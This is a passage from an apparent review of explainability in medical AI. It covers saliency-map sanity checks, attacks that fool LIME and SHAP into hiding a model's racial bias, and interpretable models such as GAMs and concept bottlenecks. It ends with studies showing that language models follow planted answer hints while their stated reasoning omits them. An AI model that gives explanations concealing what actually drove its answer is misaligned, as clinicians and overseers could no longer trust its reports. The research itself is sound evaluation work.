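By 2018 there were many ways to make a heat map but no agreed way to judge its quality. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that do not require knowing what the correct map looks like. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised the random labels. A map that explains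 what a model has learned should change a great deal in both tests. Adebayo and colleagues compare the second test to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanation stays the same after this change, it cannot have been about the link between scan and diagnosis.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM, because the maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its scores were scrambled almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the map after several layers had been randomized. Some of these maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. A radiologist could therefore see a crisp, anatomically sensible picture that would have looked much the same if the network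 had learned nothing.

The tests used everyday photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and the results depend partly on that choice. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test with images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this time, because its map for the trained model highlighted the relevant object and its map for a random model did not. This weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but it does not justify judging maps by eye. Passing also proves little, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, treats the checks as a minimum that even the most naive method should meet.

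Another kind of test compares heat maps with experts' outlines. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes one on chest X-rays, published in October 2022 and led by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, Matthew Lungren of Stanford and Adriel Saporta of New York University. Two radiologists outlined 10 kinds of finding to set the standard, and three others outlined the same images to show how well people could match it. The researchers then scored seven heat-map methods against the standard. Grad-CAM generally did best, but its overlap with the standard was on average 24% lower than the second group's, and 76% lower for lung lesions. The maps did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, although they matched the standard better than the second group did on atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation.

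The result for tubes, pacemakers and other devices is the most puzzling. The model was excellent at detecting them (0.969 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but the hottest point of the map fell on the device in only about 36% of cases. The map may have been wrong about what the model used, or it may have been right and the model had learned to recognise devices from something else in the picture. The researchers say they cannot separate these possibilities, which limits the study as a test of faithfulness. It is better evidence that a doctor who uses the highlighted area to find a small lesion will often look in the wrong place. In *Solving the 'black box'* (2022), Ridley reports the team's view that the maps were not reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

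Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that someone could hide a model's bias by exploiting the difference between real records and the artificial copies that LIME and SHAP depend on. Using data on reoffending, violent crime and credit, they built models that decided real cases purely by race or gender. LIME attributed the decisions to a harmless decoy variable in 91% to 100% of test cases. SHAP was harder to fool. One decoy displaced the real variable in 84% to 100% of cases, but two decoys did so in only 67% to 71%, and hiding the bias also changed some of the model's decisions.

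None of the data was medical, and the attack needs a dishonest developer. Still, if a hospital runs SHAP on a supplier's sealed model and finds no sign of race, it can't treat that as proof that the model doesn't use race. *SHLIME* (2025) is one attempt to make the two methods resist this manipulation. Honest developers face a milder version of the problem, because their explanations also depend on the model's output for unrealistic patients, which ordinary accuracy tests don't check.

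### Comparisons from 2026

More recent work has measured the differences between methods on medical data. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (Costa da Silva, June 2026) compared five methods on lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients. Three networks learned to detect tumour in small squares cut from microscope slides. The study measured how closely each heat map overlapped the pathologists' outlines on 2,847 squares, scoring a perfect match as 1. It also ran an ablation test, deleting the pixels that each map ranked highest and recording how far the predicted probability of tumour fell. A larger fall suggests a more faithful map.

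| Method | Overlap with pathologists' outlines (best network) | Average fall in probability after deletion (all networks) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ (a refinement of Grad-CAM) | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, average of three ways to divide the image | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
| LIME, square grids | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

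As the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness would suggest, the map that best matched the pathologists was not the one that did best in the ablation test. Costa da Silva recommends Grad-CAM++ for routine work and SHAP for selected difficult cases, partly because of computing time. A slide contains 10,000 to 50,000 squares, so the slower version of LIME would take at least 87 hours per slide on one processor.

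The ranking needs replication before a hospital relies on it. The study reports no significant difference in overlap between Grad-CAM++ and SHAP (p = 0.12), which is hard to reconcile with its confidence intervals, 0.515 to 0.525 for one method and 0.453 to 0.467 for the other. The overlap scores also leave out maps that highlighted almost nothing, and they cover only tumours that the network detected correctly, although doctors most need help when the network is wrong. Deletion leaves holes in the square of tissue, making it unlike anything in the training data, so some of the fall in probability may be a reaction to the damage.

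Costa da Silva also argues that the networks must have learned real signs of disease, because the more accurate ones produced maps closer to the pathologists' outlines (a correlation of 0.81). This is weak evidence, since there were only three networks and their accuracy differed little. Costa da Silva is further reassured by the overlap between methods, which ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 on a somewhat more lenient measure. But two methods can agree because a picture has a few conspicuous features, such as large dark nuclei, which the edge detector in the 2018 tests would probably have found too.

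Explanation methods disagree more sharply on text. Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, studied a model that classifies medical studies by whether their methods were rigorous. They explained its classifications of 200 studies, deliberately including more uncertain cases than a random sample would. SHAP and integrated gradients did almost equally well in an ablation test, scoring 0.222 and 0.225, but their scores for individual words had a correlation of only 0.367.

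Two explanations can score about equally on the usual test of faithfulness and still highlight different words. One likely reason is redundancy. If a summary contains "randomized", "blind" and "placebo", deleting any of several combinations may change the prediction. The methods also use different baselines: integrated gradients compares the text with an empty text, while SHAP hides parts of it. Neither explanation is necessarily wrong, but a doctor who sees only one will not learn that another respectable method would have produced a different one.

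Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI language model, explain the classifier's output. It could hide words, see how the output changed and then give every word a score. These scores reached only 0.025 to 0.029 in the ablation test and were almost unrelated to those of the other two methods. Access to the right experiments was not enough to make GPT-4o's explanations faithful. Much stronger language models now exist, so this result may not reflect what they can do.

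### The case for post-hoc methods in development

Defenders of these methods can accept most of this evidence and still argue that developers should use them, because developers can check each lead before anyone acts on it.

In the best-known demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. Twenty-seven graduate students who had studied machine learning saw 10 of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without LIME explanations and then with them. Before the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The test was small, and because it did not include a good classifier, it cannot show whether explanations would also have reduced the students'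 trust in one.

Another of their experiments does include such a comparison. Two classifiers sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones. The first was 94.0% accurate on posts from the original collection but only 57.3% accurate on new web pages, because it relied on accidental words such as "Posting" from the message headers. The second, trained with many such words removed, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. The usual test, accuracy on posts from the original collection, would have led people to choose the first classifier, but most of the lay people who saw explanations for both chose the second, better one. In a follow-up, others improved the first classifier by marking suspicious words for deletion, which took about 11 minutes over three rounds.

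Clinical data contain similar spurious correlations. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a dataset in which the patient's identification number was strongly correlated with the outcome, a fault that would be obvious in any explanation that listed the number. Auditors have since found medical image models relying on comparable shortcuts. A developer of the pneumonia model could look into the asthma effect in the treatment records and perhaps find the reason for it, which SHAP leaves out. A doctor at the bedside has no time to do this, so the defence does not apply to the clinician in the original flu example.

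A map that highlights snow, or a marker in the corner of an X-ray, gives the developer something to investigate, but a map that highlights the lung doesn't prove that the model uses the right evidence, as the tests with random weights showed. Some developers still treat maps as such proof. *ViTCNN* (2026) presents a model that diagnoses disease from cervical and breast images, with heat maps from Grad-CAM and LIME. A specialist looked at some of the maps and found that they matched known signs of disease. The paper concludes from this that the model relies on clinically meaningful regions and not on background artefacts, but the specialist could judge only whether the maps were plausible. Covering the highlighted regions and rerunning the model would have been a more direct test.

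## Models built to be readable

A developer can avoid many of the problems with post-hoc explanations by restricting the form of the model before training it. If the model is a short sum or a list of rules, it can serve as its own explanation. The restriction might make the model less accurate, and the main dispute about these models is how often it does.

### Points scores

Doctors have used readable models for decades. CURB-65, a pneumonia score, gives one point each for confusion, urea above 7 mmol/L, a breathing rate of at least 30 a minute, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. The Pneumonia Severity Index uses 20 variables. *The Battle of the Pneumonia Predictors* explains that doctors use both to help decide whether to treat a patient at home, in hospital or in intensive care. *Development and validation of a new scoring system for prognostic prediction* reports that the Pneumonia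 Severity Index is hard to use in a busy hospital and that CURB-65 predicts deaths almost as well.

If the invented patient breathes 32 times a minute and meets none of the other criteria, the CURB-65 score is 1, which anyone can verify in seconds. Asthma is not one of the criteria, so the score cannot treat it as protective, but it also cannot use asthma in any other way.

A computer can also design a points score. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes programs that search for the whole-number points that minimise

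(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of items)

where λ is the price of an extra item. With λ = 0.01, the program adds an item only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. This search is computationally hard. Rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model is much easier, but Rudin warns that the resulting scores tend to be inaccurate.

### Additive models

CURB-65 treats a breathing rate of 31 the same as one of 50. A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces fixed points with a curve for each input:

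log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here p is the predicted risk, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. The intercept β₀ sets the baseline. Each curve f, learned from data, turns the value of one input into a positive or negative contribution. Some versions add a few terms for pairs of inputs. The right-hand side adds up to a total, which the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)) converts back into a risk. The explainable boosting machine, a common type of GAM, builds its curves from many small decision trees.

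The invented patient's model is a simple GAM in which a finding contributes nothing if it is absent:

| Term | Contribution to log-odds | Running total | Risk at that total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.20 | −2.20 | 10% |
| Asthma | −0.90 | −3.10 | 4% |
| Rapid breathing | +0.65 | −2.45 | 8% |

These three contributions also produce the 18% for rapid breathing alone. The effects of the two findings add up in log-odds, although they seemed to interact when the first section compared percentages. Asthma subtracts 0.90 whether the model receives it first or second. In percentage points, its effect was −6 or −10 depending on the order, and its Shapley value was the average of the two.

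A clinician can read the asthma term directly. Its contribution of −0.90 multiplies the predicted odds of death by about 0.41 for every patient with asthma. The clinician can then question whether asthma really protects people with pneumonia, but as with the SHAP chart, answering that requires the treatment records.

If the clinician concludes that the effect is misleading, a developer can set the term to zero. The invented patient's total then becomes −1.55 and the risk 18%, above the 15% at which the hospital in the earlier example calls a specialist. The developer could also make the term positive. A value of +0.30 would give a risk of 22%, but it would come from the clinician's judgement, since the data support a negative one. Either edit changes the predictions for all patients with asthma, so it needs more scrutiny than correcting one patient's record.

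### How asthma came to look protective

The invented case simplifies a real one from the mid-1990s. A large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks made the most accurate predictions. Another program produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowered the risk of death. According to the paper, patients with asthma had usually gone straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

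The project rejected the neural networks and used logistic regression, a GAM in which each variable's effect is a straight line. The researchers knew several ways to correct a neural network that rated asthma patients as low-risk, but they were more worried about similar patterns they had not found. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned to rate them as low-risk too.

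Caruana and colleagues later trained a GAM with pair terms on 14,199 patients from one of the project's datasets, and the asthma effect reappeared. The model also counted chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, which the original project had not noticed. The odd shape of the heart rate curve led the researchers to discover that the records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because normal rates had all been entered as zero.

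The intensive-care explanation is plausible, but Caruana and colleagues present no treatment data to support it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022), which Caruana co-wrote, says only that researchers suspect it is correct.

Wang and colleagues built a tool for editing GAMs and used it with a physician to repair the pneumonia model. They set the asthma term to zero and raised the age curve for patients over 100, whose predicted risk had dropped to that of people 30 years younger. The second edit lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004 and caused false alarms for two of the 28 patients it affected. The tool records every edit and can reverse it.

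An edit that lowers accuracy on old records may still be right, because those records reflect the treatment that past patients received. People may also disagree about what needs correcting. When Wang and colleagues tested the tool with seven data scientists on a loan model, some raised part of a curve that others thought was correct. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

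*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests another remedy, which is to add a missing input that is closely correlated with asthma and retrain the model. Asthma by itself would then probably raise the predicted risk. However, the hospital must know the new input when it makes the prediction. Treatment intensity would not qualify, because treatment has not started at admission.

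### Correlated inputs and oversized models

Reading one curve at a time can mislead when inputs are correlated. Suppose the invented patient's model also has an input for inhaler use, and that almost everyone with asthma uses an inhaler while almost nobody else does. Training could then divide the −0.90 between the two inputs in many ways:

| Version | Asthma term | Inhaler term | Total for a patient with both |
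|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.90 | 0 | −0.90 |
| B | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.90 |
| C | +0.30 | −1.20 | −0.90 |

All three versions make nearly the same predictions. In version B, setting the asthma term to zero would remove only half the effect. In version C, the asthma term looks medically sensible, and the dangerous pattern appears in the inhaler term instead. Caruana and colleagues warn that curves can change when developers add or remove correlated inputs and retrain.

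*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on American health survey data to identify people who had already had a heart attack. With the same threshold for everyone, the explainable boosting machine identified 89.0% of the men who had had one but only 75.4% of the women. Over five runs, the average gap was 12.8 points. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced it to 4.3 points, and the researchers attribute the remainder to other answers that stand in for sex. Also adjusting the intercept separately for men and women reduced the gap to 1.0 point. Being able to read the model's terms helped to show where the gap came from, but using a separate threshold for each sex, which is possible with any model, reduced it to 1.3 points without any editing.

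Some models built to be readable are too large to read in practice. Caruana and colleagues built a generalized additive model with 4,456 terms to predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. They argue that it is still intelligible because often fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient, but Rudin says a person can keep only about seven items in mind.

For three example patients, Caruana and colleagues show the six terms that raised the risk most. One patient had a 93% risk, mainly because of 40 earlier hospital stays, many of them recent. A clinician can read a list like this quickly, but it omits the terms that lowered the risk. For the invented pneumonia patient, the list would include rapid breathing but not asthma.

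### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that people should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions rather than try to explain opaque ones. An explanation that matched the opaque model perfectly would make that model unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user can't tell whether the current case is in the other 10%. Even an accurate explanation may leave out too much. For example, Rudin shows that two heat maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", look essentially the same.

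Opaque models also make it harder to consider information outside the database. If clinicians can see that a pneumonia model has no term for a recent organ transplant, they know to allow for it themselves. Complicated models also lead to more data-entry errors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, an American score for predicting reoffending that uses more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

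A narrow explanation can be exactly right, so the claim that every explanation must be wrong somewhere is too strong. "Without asthma, the score would be 18%" is exactly true of the invented patient's model, although it gives little information about other patients. The criticism applies better to methods that approximate the model, such as LIME. Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested LIME on their explainable boosting machine, whose most important inputs they could calculate exactly. Only about six of LIME's top ten inputs were in the true top ten.

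Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a stricter version of this rule, requiring the deployer to prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. Rudin acknowledges that companies profit from secret models, that readable ones can take more expert time and computing, and that too broad a rule could discourage useful products. A weaker proposal would only require companies to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. That seems a modest demand for medical software, and it would let hospitals see what they gain by accepting an opaque model.

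### The cost in accuracy on tabular data

Rudin calls the idea that interpretable models must be less accurate a myth, particularly for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as lab values and diagnoses. Comparisons usually measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) offers a broader comparison than the medical studies.

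| Task | Additive model | Logistic regression | Best opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia (Caruana and colleagues) | 0.8576 | 0.8432 | 0.8493 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days (Caruana and colleagues) | 0.7833 | 0.7523 | 0.7835 |
| Past heart attack, 442,067 survey respondents (Bin Tareaf and colleagues) | 0.8430 | 0.8405 | 0.8440 |
| Average over 40 datasets (*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*) | 0.9188 | not reported | 0.9174 |

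The additive models match or come very close to the best opaque ones. The heart attack study is the most careful of these comparisons because it set its margin for "no worse" at 0.005 in advance and tried ten models, including two large ones pretrained for tables. In that study, the choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. Removing two inputs that often follow a heart diagnosis, earlier angina and a chest CT scan, lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05. The ten models then differed by only 0.0045. The data were people's own reports of past heart attacks, so hospital records might give a different result.

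The additive model's small lead in the last row comes from 16 synthetic datasets. The published averages imply that LightGBM, an opaque model made of decision trees, was ahead by about 0.001 on the other 24. Two readable models that were more compact trailed the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points in the same study, so accuracy and compactness can conflict even among readable models.

Very simple models sometimes lose much more accuracy. In the 1990s pneumonia project, logistic regression scored 0.77 on one dataset and a neural network scored 0.86. *XNNTab* (2025) reports a non-medical dataset on which logistic regression scored 0.476 on a measure of classification accuracy, a decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.844, and XGBoost, another opaque tree model, scored 0.942. But simple scores can also do well. According to *Risk Prediction Models for Mortality in Community-Acquired Pneumonia*,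 the Pneumonia Severity Index had an AUC of 0.84 in the 14,199 patients its developers used to derive it. These may be the same patients as in the Caruana study.

*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study of 16 biological and pharmaceutical tasks in which decision trees and rule lists were only slightly less accurate than opaque models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that models designed to be very sparse took significantly longer to train. So Rudin is largely right about tabular clinical data, as long as developers try flexible additive models as well as the simplest ones.

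### Images

A single pixel has no clinical meaning, so a curve for each pixel would explain nothing. Developers therefore use a neural network to extract more meaningful features from the image and make only the later steps readable.

A concept bottleneck model predicts named findings, then calculates the diagnosis from them. For chest X-rays, the findings might include areas of opacity or an enlarged heart, as in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026). Suppose such a model gives a patient's X-ray a score of 0.9 for consolidation and diagnoses pneumonia. A radiologist who sees no consolidation can change the score to 0 and check whether the diagnosis changes, but can't see how the network got 0.9 from the pixels.

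Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, built a concept bottleneck for ovarian ultrasound at the Mayo Clinic, using 34 concepts such as fluid in the abdomen and solid parts of a cyst. On the first test set, its accuracy was 0.85, compared with 0.89 for the opaque baseline, a difference of about seven of the 164 cases. On a second set of 644 cases from outside the original data, it scored 0.74 and the baseline 0.73. On a public set of 1,000 chest X-rays, the bottleneck scored 57.0% and the baseline 53.7%. These results are encouraging but too small and inconsistent to show that image models can generally be made readable without losing accuracy.

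The team also searched for concept changes that corrected wrong predictions and used them to retrain the model's final step. Accuracy rose to 0.753 on the second ultrasound set and stayed the same on the first. The team describes this method as separating causal concepts from spurious ones, but a flipped prediction, as with any counterfactual, shows only that the model's final step uses the concept.

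Concept scores can also carry hidden information, a problem known as leakage. The hypothetical X-ray network from the first section might output 0.91 for consolidation when the portable machine's marker is present and 0.89 when it is absent. The final step could learn to use that difference, while the screen would still show "consolidation". *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that leakage makes such models harder to interpret and correct. A radiologist who overwrote the 0.91 would also unknowingly erase the marker's signal.

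*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining. The shuffled labels carry no information about the images, so a model that relies on what the concepts mean should do no better than guessing. One existing design leaked strongly because its final step picked up information about the answer from the exact concept scores. Some designs reduce this risk by rounding each score to yes or no.

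A low leakage score can be misleading too. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design had a leakage score of 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck, but only because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that some leakage is acceptable, partly because forcing a model to use only the concepts can make it much less accurate. That trade-off may suit a developer, but a clinician would need to know that the diagnosis is only partly based on the listed findings.

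A prototype network compares parts of an image with examples, called prototypes, that it learned in training. ProtoPNet, an influential early version, converts each region of the image into a list of numbers and measures how close it is to each prototype. It keeps the best match for each prototype and adds up the weighted matches to score each diagnosis. It explains the result by showing which areas of the image resemble areas in earlier images. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) favours prototypes that correspond to real patients, because a doctor could then open the earlier patient's record.

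A prototype-based explanation doesn't show what makes two image areas alike, which could be diseased tissue, brightness or a printed marker. In *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), Le, Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 101 medical imaging papers in detail and found that only 26 offered explicit explanations based on parts of images or whole cases. Four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful. Many of the other papers used prototypes for different purposes, such as learning from a few labelled images.

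### Free text

There is much less evidence for free text. Wang and colleagues describe a GAM for predicting sepsis treatment in children that used 83 keywords, such as "pain" and "fever", from a short statement of why each child had come to hospital. Caruana and colleagues' readmission model included summaries of doctors' notes among its inputs. Both models needed the text reduced to separate inputs first. This can lose a lot of information, since a simple keyword search treats "no fever" as a mention of fever. Neither study compared its model with one that read the full notes, so the results for tables provide little evidence about whether a readable model could replace a language model.

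### Reasoning over a knowledge graph

A symbolic reasoner applies explicit rules to knowledge that people have written down. A knowledge graph stores that knowledge as links, for example between dengue and a low platelet count. *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, Sil and Sarkar, 2026) describes an engine that explains the output of such a reasoner. The reasoner, which Das introduced in *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping* (2026), scores how well a patient's findings match each disease. The engine leaves these scores unchanged and records the facts and rules behind each conclusion and recommendation.

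One rule recommends a test if a critical finding is missing and the hospital's policy lists a test for it. In one example, the engine assessed a patient for dengue. The patient's concentrated blood and mildly low platelets matched dengue strongly, the measured white cell count did not fit, and there was no result for NS1, a dengue antigen. The engine treats only the missing NS1 result as a possible reason for a test. When the researchers made it treat poorly matching or partly recorded findings as missing too, its recommendations changed in 20 of 90 traces and ten calls for urgent review disappeared.

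The evaluation covered 11,289 patients from public datasets, with 6,720 in dengue and malaria datasets and 4,569 in an influenza dataset. Each patient had a trace for each of the three diseases, for a total of 33,867, and every trace contained a list of facts and a report. A full rerun for 30 patients passed all the planned checks, and a separate validator caught all 450 errors the researchers planted. However, some steps in a trace keep no more than eight findings, and the researchers call the traces partial records.

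Das and colleagues conclude that the engine's structure can be audited, but that its clinical correctness and usefulness need separate evaluation. A wrong medical rule would produce a trace as tidy as that of a correct one. If the data wrongly marked an NS1 result as present, the engine could withhold a necessary test while appearing to follow its rules. The diagnosis is also harder to trace than the recommendations, because the reasoner assigns it with a clustering method that divides patients into two groups by similarity. A dengue diagnosis may therefore depend partly on which other patients are in the dataset.

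## Whether a language model's stated reasoning drives its answer

The engine that Das and colleagues built records the facts and rules behind each recommendation. A language model can write a similar record in better prose, but it generates that record in the same way as any other text, and the stated steps may have had little influence on the answer. Researchers test this by changing, for example, a finding in the question or a step in the reasoning, and checking whether the answer changes. On medical exam questions it usually doesn't, but this is hard to interpret because there can be good medical reasons for the answer to stay the same.

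### How written steps can help produce an answer

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, and some questions need more than one token's worth. When the model writes down an intermediate result, the result becomes part of the input for every later token. Suppose the dose of a drug is 7 mg per kilogram of body weight, reduced by a third for poor kidney function, and the patient weighs 83 kg. A model that answers at once has to do both calculations before it writes the first digit. If it first writes that 7 × 83 is 581, it then only has to take two-thirds of 581 to get about 387 mg.

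On difficult tasks, a model's written steps may be part of its computation and not just a description of it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept this in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a position paper that is mostly critical of stated reasoning. But higher accuracy with written steps does not prove that the model used their meaning. The paper cites experiments in which models solved more problems after researchers added meaningless tokens such as dots. In another experiment, models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning.

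Written reasoning can influence a model's answer only if it comes before the answer, so an explanation that a doctor requests afterwards cannot have influenced it. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (2024) used some prompts that asked for an answer alone and others that told the model to think step by step first. Some models also generate long reasoning that the user never sees, followed by a shorter explanation that may leave out whatever mattered in the hidden reasoning.

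### Why the text can leave out or misstate the cause

Many parts of a language model work in parallel, but text is a single sequence, so the model's stated reasoning may leave out some of its computation. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model asked for 24 ÷ 3 may recall the answer, recognise the numbers from the multiplication table for 8 and compute the division, all at once, and then describe only a long division. Most of the evidence for this comes from small models, so it is less certain how far it applies to large ones.

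When a model has parallel routes to an answer, removing a written step may also leave the answer unchanged. In one of their examples, a model still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step stating that 12 × 12 is 144. The deleted step is true and relevant, but the model has another way to reach the answer.

Language models are trained on many textbook explanations, so a model can produce one regardless of how it reached its answer. It might reach the right diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then explain it with standard medical knowledge. A doctor could use that explanation to check the diagnosis, but would not learn from it that the model might fail on an unfamiliar case.

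Sometimes the written reasoning clearly misstates how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 instead of 13, then uses 13 in the next step without correcting the error. In the dose example, this would be like the model writing 518 instead of 581 and still arriving at 387 mg. A pharmacist who followed the written steps would get 345 mg.

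### Four criteria for faithful reasoning

Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four criteria. To apply them to the invented pneumonia patient, suppose a language model reads the chart and a referral letter in which another doctor suggests treatment at home. The model writes that the patient's oxygen level is steady and recommends treatment at home.

| Criterion | What it requires | How the explanation for the invented patient could fail |
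|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step makes a difference to the answer | Changing "steady" to "falling" in the written reasoning leaves the advice the same |
| Causal dependence | The answer depends on the written reasoning, not on something else | The model takes its advice from the letter and would give it whatever steps it wrote |
| Completeness | The text includes every factor that was critical to the answer | The oxygen level mattered, but so did the letter, which the text omits |
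| Soundness | The steps follow the standards of correct reasoning | The text argues that asthma makes pneumonia less dangerous |

Completeness requires an account only of the causes that mattered, not of every internal computation. Barez and colleagues describe all four criteria as necessary, but they also say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason badly. They seem right that soundness is not strictly required. If the model did treat asthma as protective, an explanation that included this would be faithful, and a developer would very much want to see it.

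Clinicians can judge whether stated reasoning is sound by reading it, but they can't judge the other three criteria that way. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, set out 1-to-5 scales for qualities such as whether each inference is defensible and whether any critical step is missing. They warn that a high score is not evidence about the process inside the model.

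Medical AI researchers often treat a model's stated reasoning as evidence of how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mentioned chain-of-thought, and had GPT-4o sort them by how much they relied on it as an explanation. It classified 217 as papers whose method or safety argument would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers (40%), and the team also checked this result by hand. The sample includes only research papers selected for using stated reasoning, so the 40% does not measure how many hospital products depend on it.

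### Hint tests

In a hint test, researchers add a suggestion to the prompt, then check whether the model follows it and whether its explanation mentions it. Barez and colleagues describe the best-known early example, a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues that put the correct option in the same position in every worked example in a prompt. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for a new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and argued for the chosen option. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues placed an answer directly in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

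Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, applied the test to medicine with three models released in 2025. They used 100 questions from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each question and asked the model to explain its reasoning in two to four sentences before answering.

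| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Wrong hints followed | Explanations that mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half the cases where the hint was wrong, but never when it was right. Claude followed the wrong hint 80% of the time whether or not its explanation mentioned it. A doctor who read "as the hint indicates" would at least have a reason to discount the advice. The other two models' explanations showed no sign of the hint's influence.

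The test is harsh because a line saying which answer is correct, apparently from the person who set the question, is close to an instruction. The program that looked for acknowledgements recognised only certain phrases containing the word "hint", so it would have missed "the answer provided is B". Afolabi and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found no errors, but they treat their figures as lower bounds. Even so, accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points, and two models' explanations never mentioned the added line, which was the obvious cause.

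Real charts contain many hints. If the language model in the invented case took its advice from the referral letter, the hospital doctor would see what looked like two independent opinions in favour of treatment at home when there was only one. Because the explanation mentions the oxygen level, the model's advice would seem to be based on the patient's findings.

Afolabi and colleagues also repeated Turpin's position test, using three worked examples in which the correct option was always B. When the right answer to the new question was not B, the models still chose B only 1% to 2% of the time. The pattern hardly influenced the answers, so there was no reason to mention it in the explanations. Afolabi and colleagues also describe MedOmni-45°, a 2025 benchmark that tests medical reasoning under seven kinds of hint. It measures accuracy, acknowledgement of the hint and resistance to misleading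 hints. No model balanced safety and performance well.

### Whether leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful

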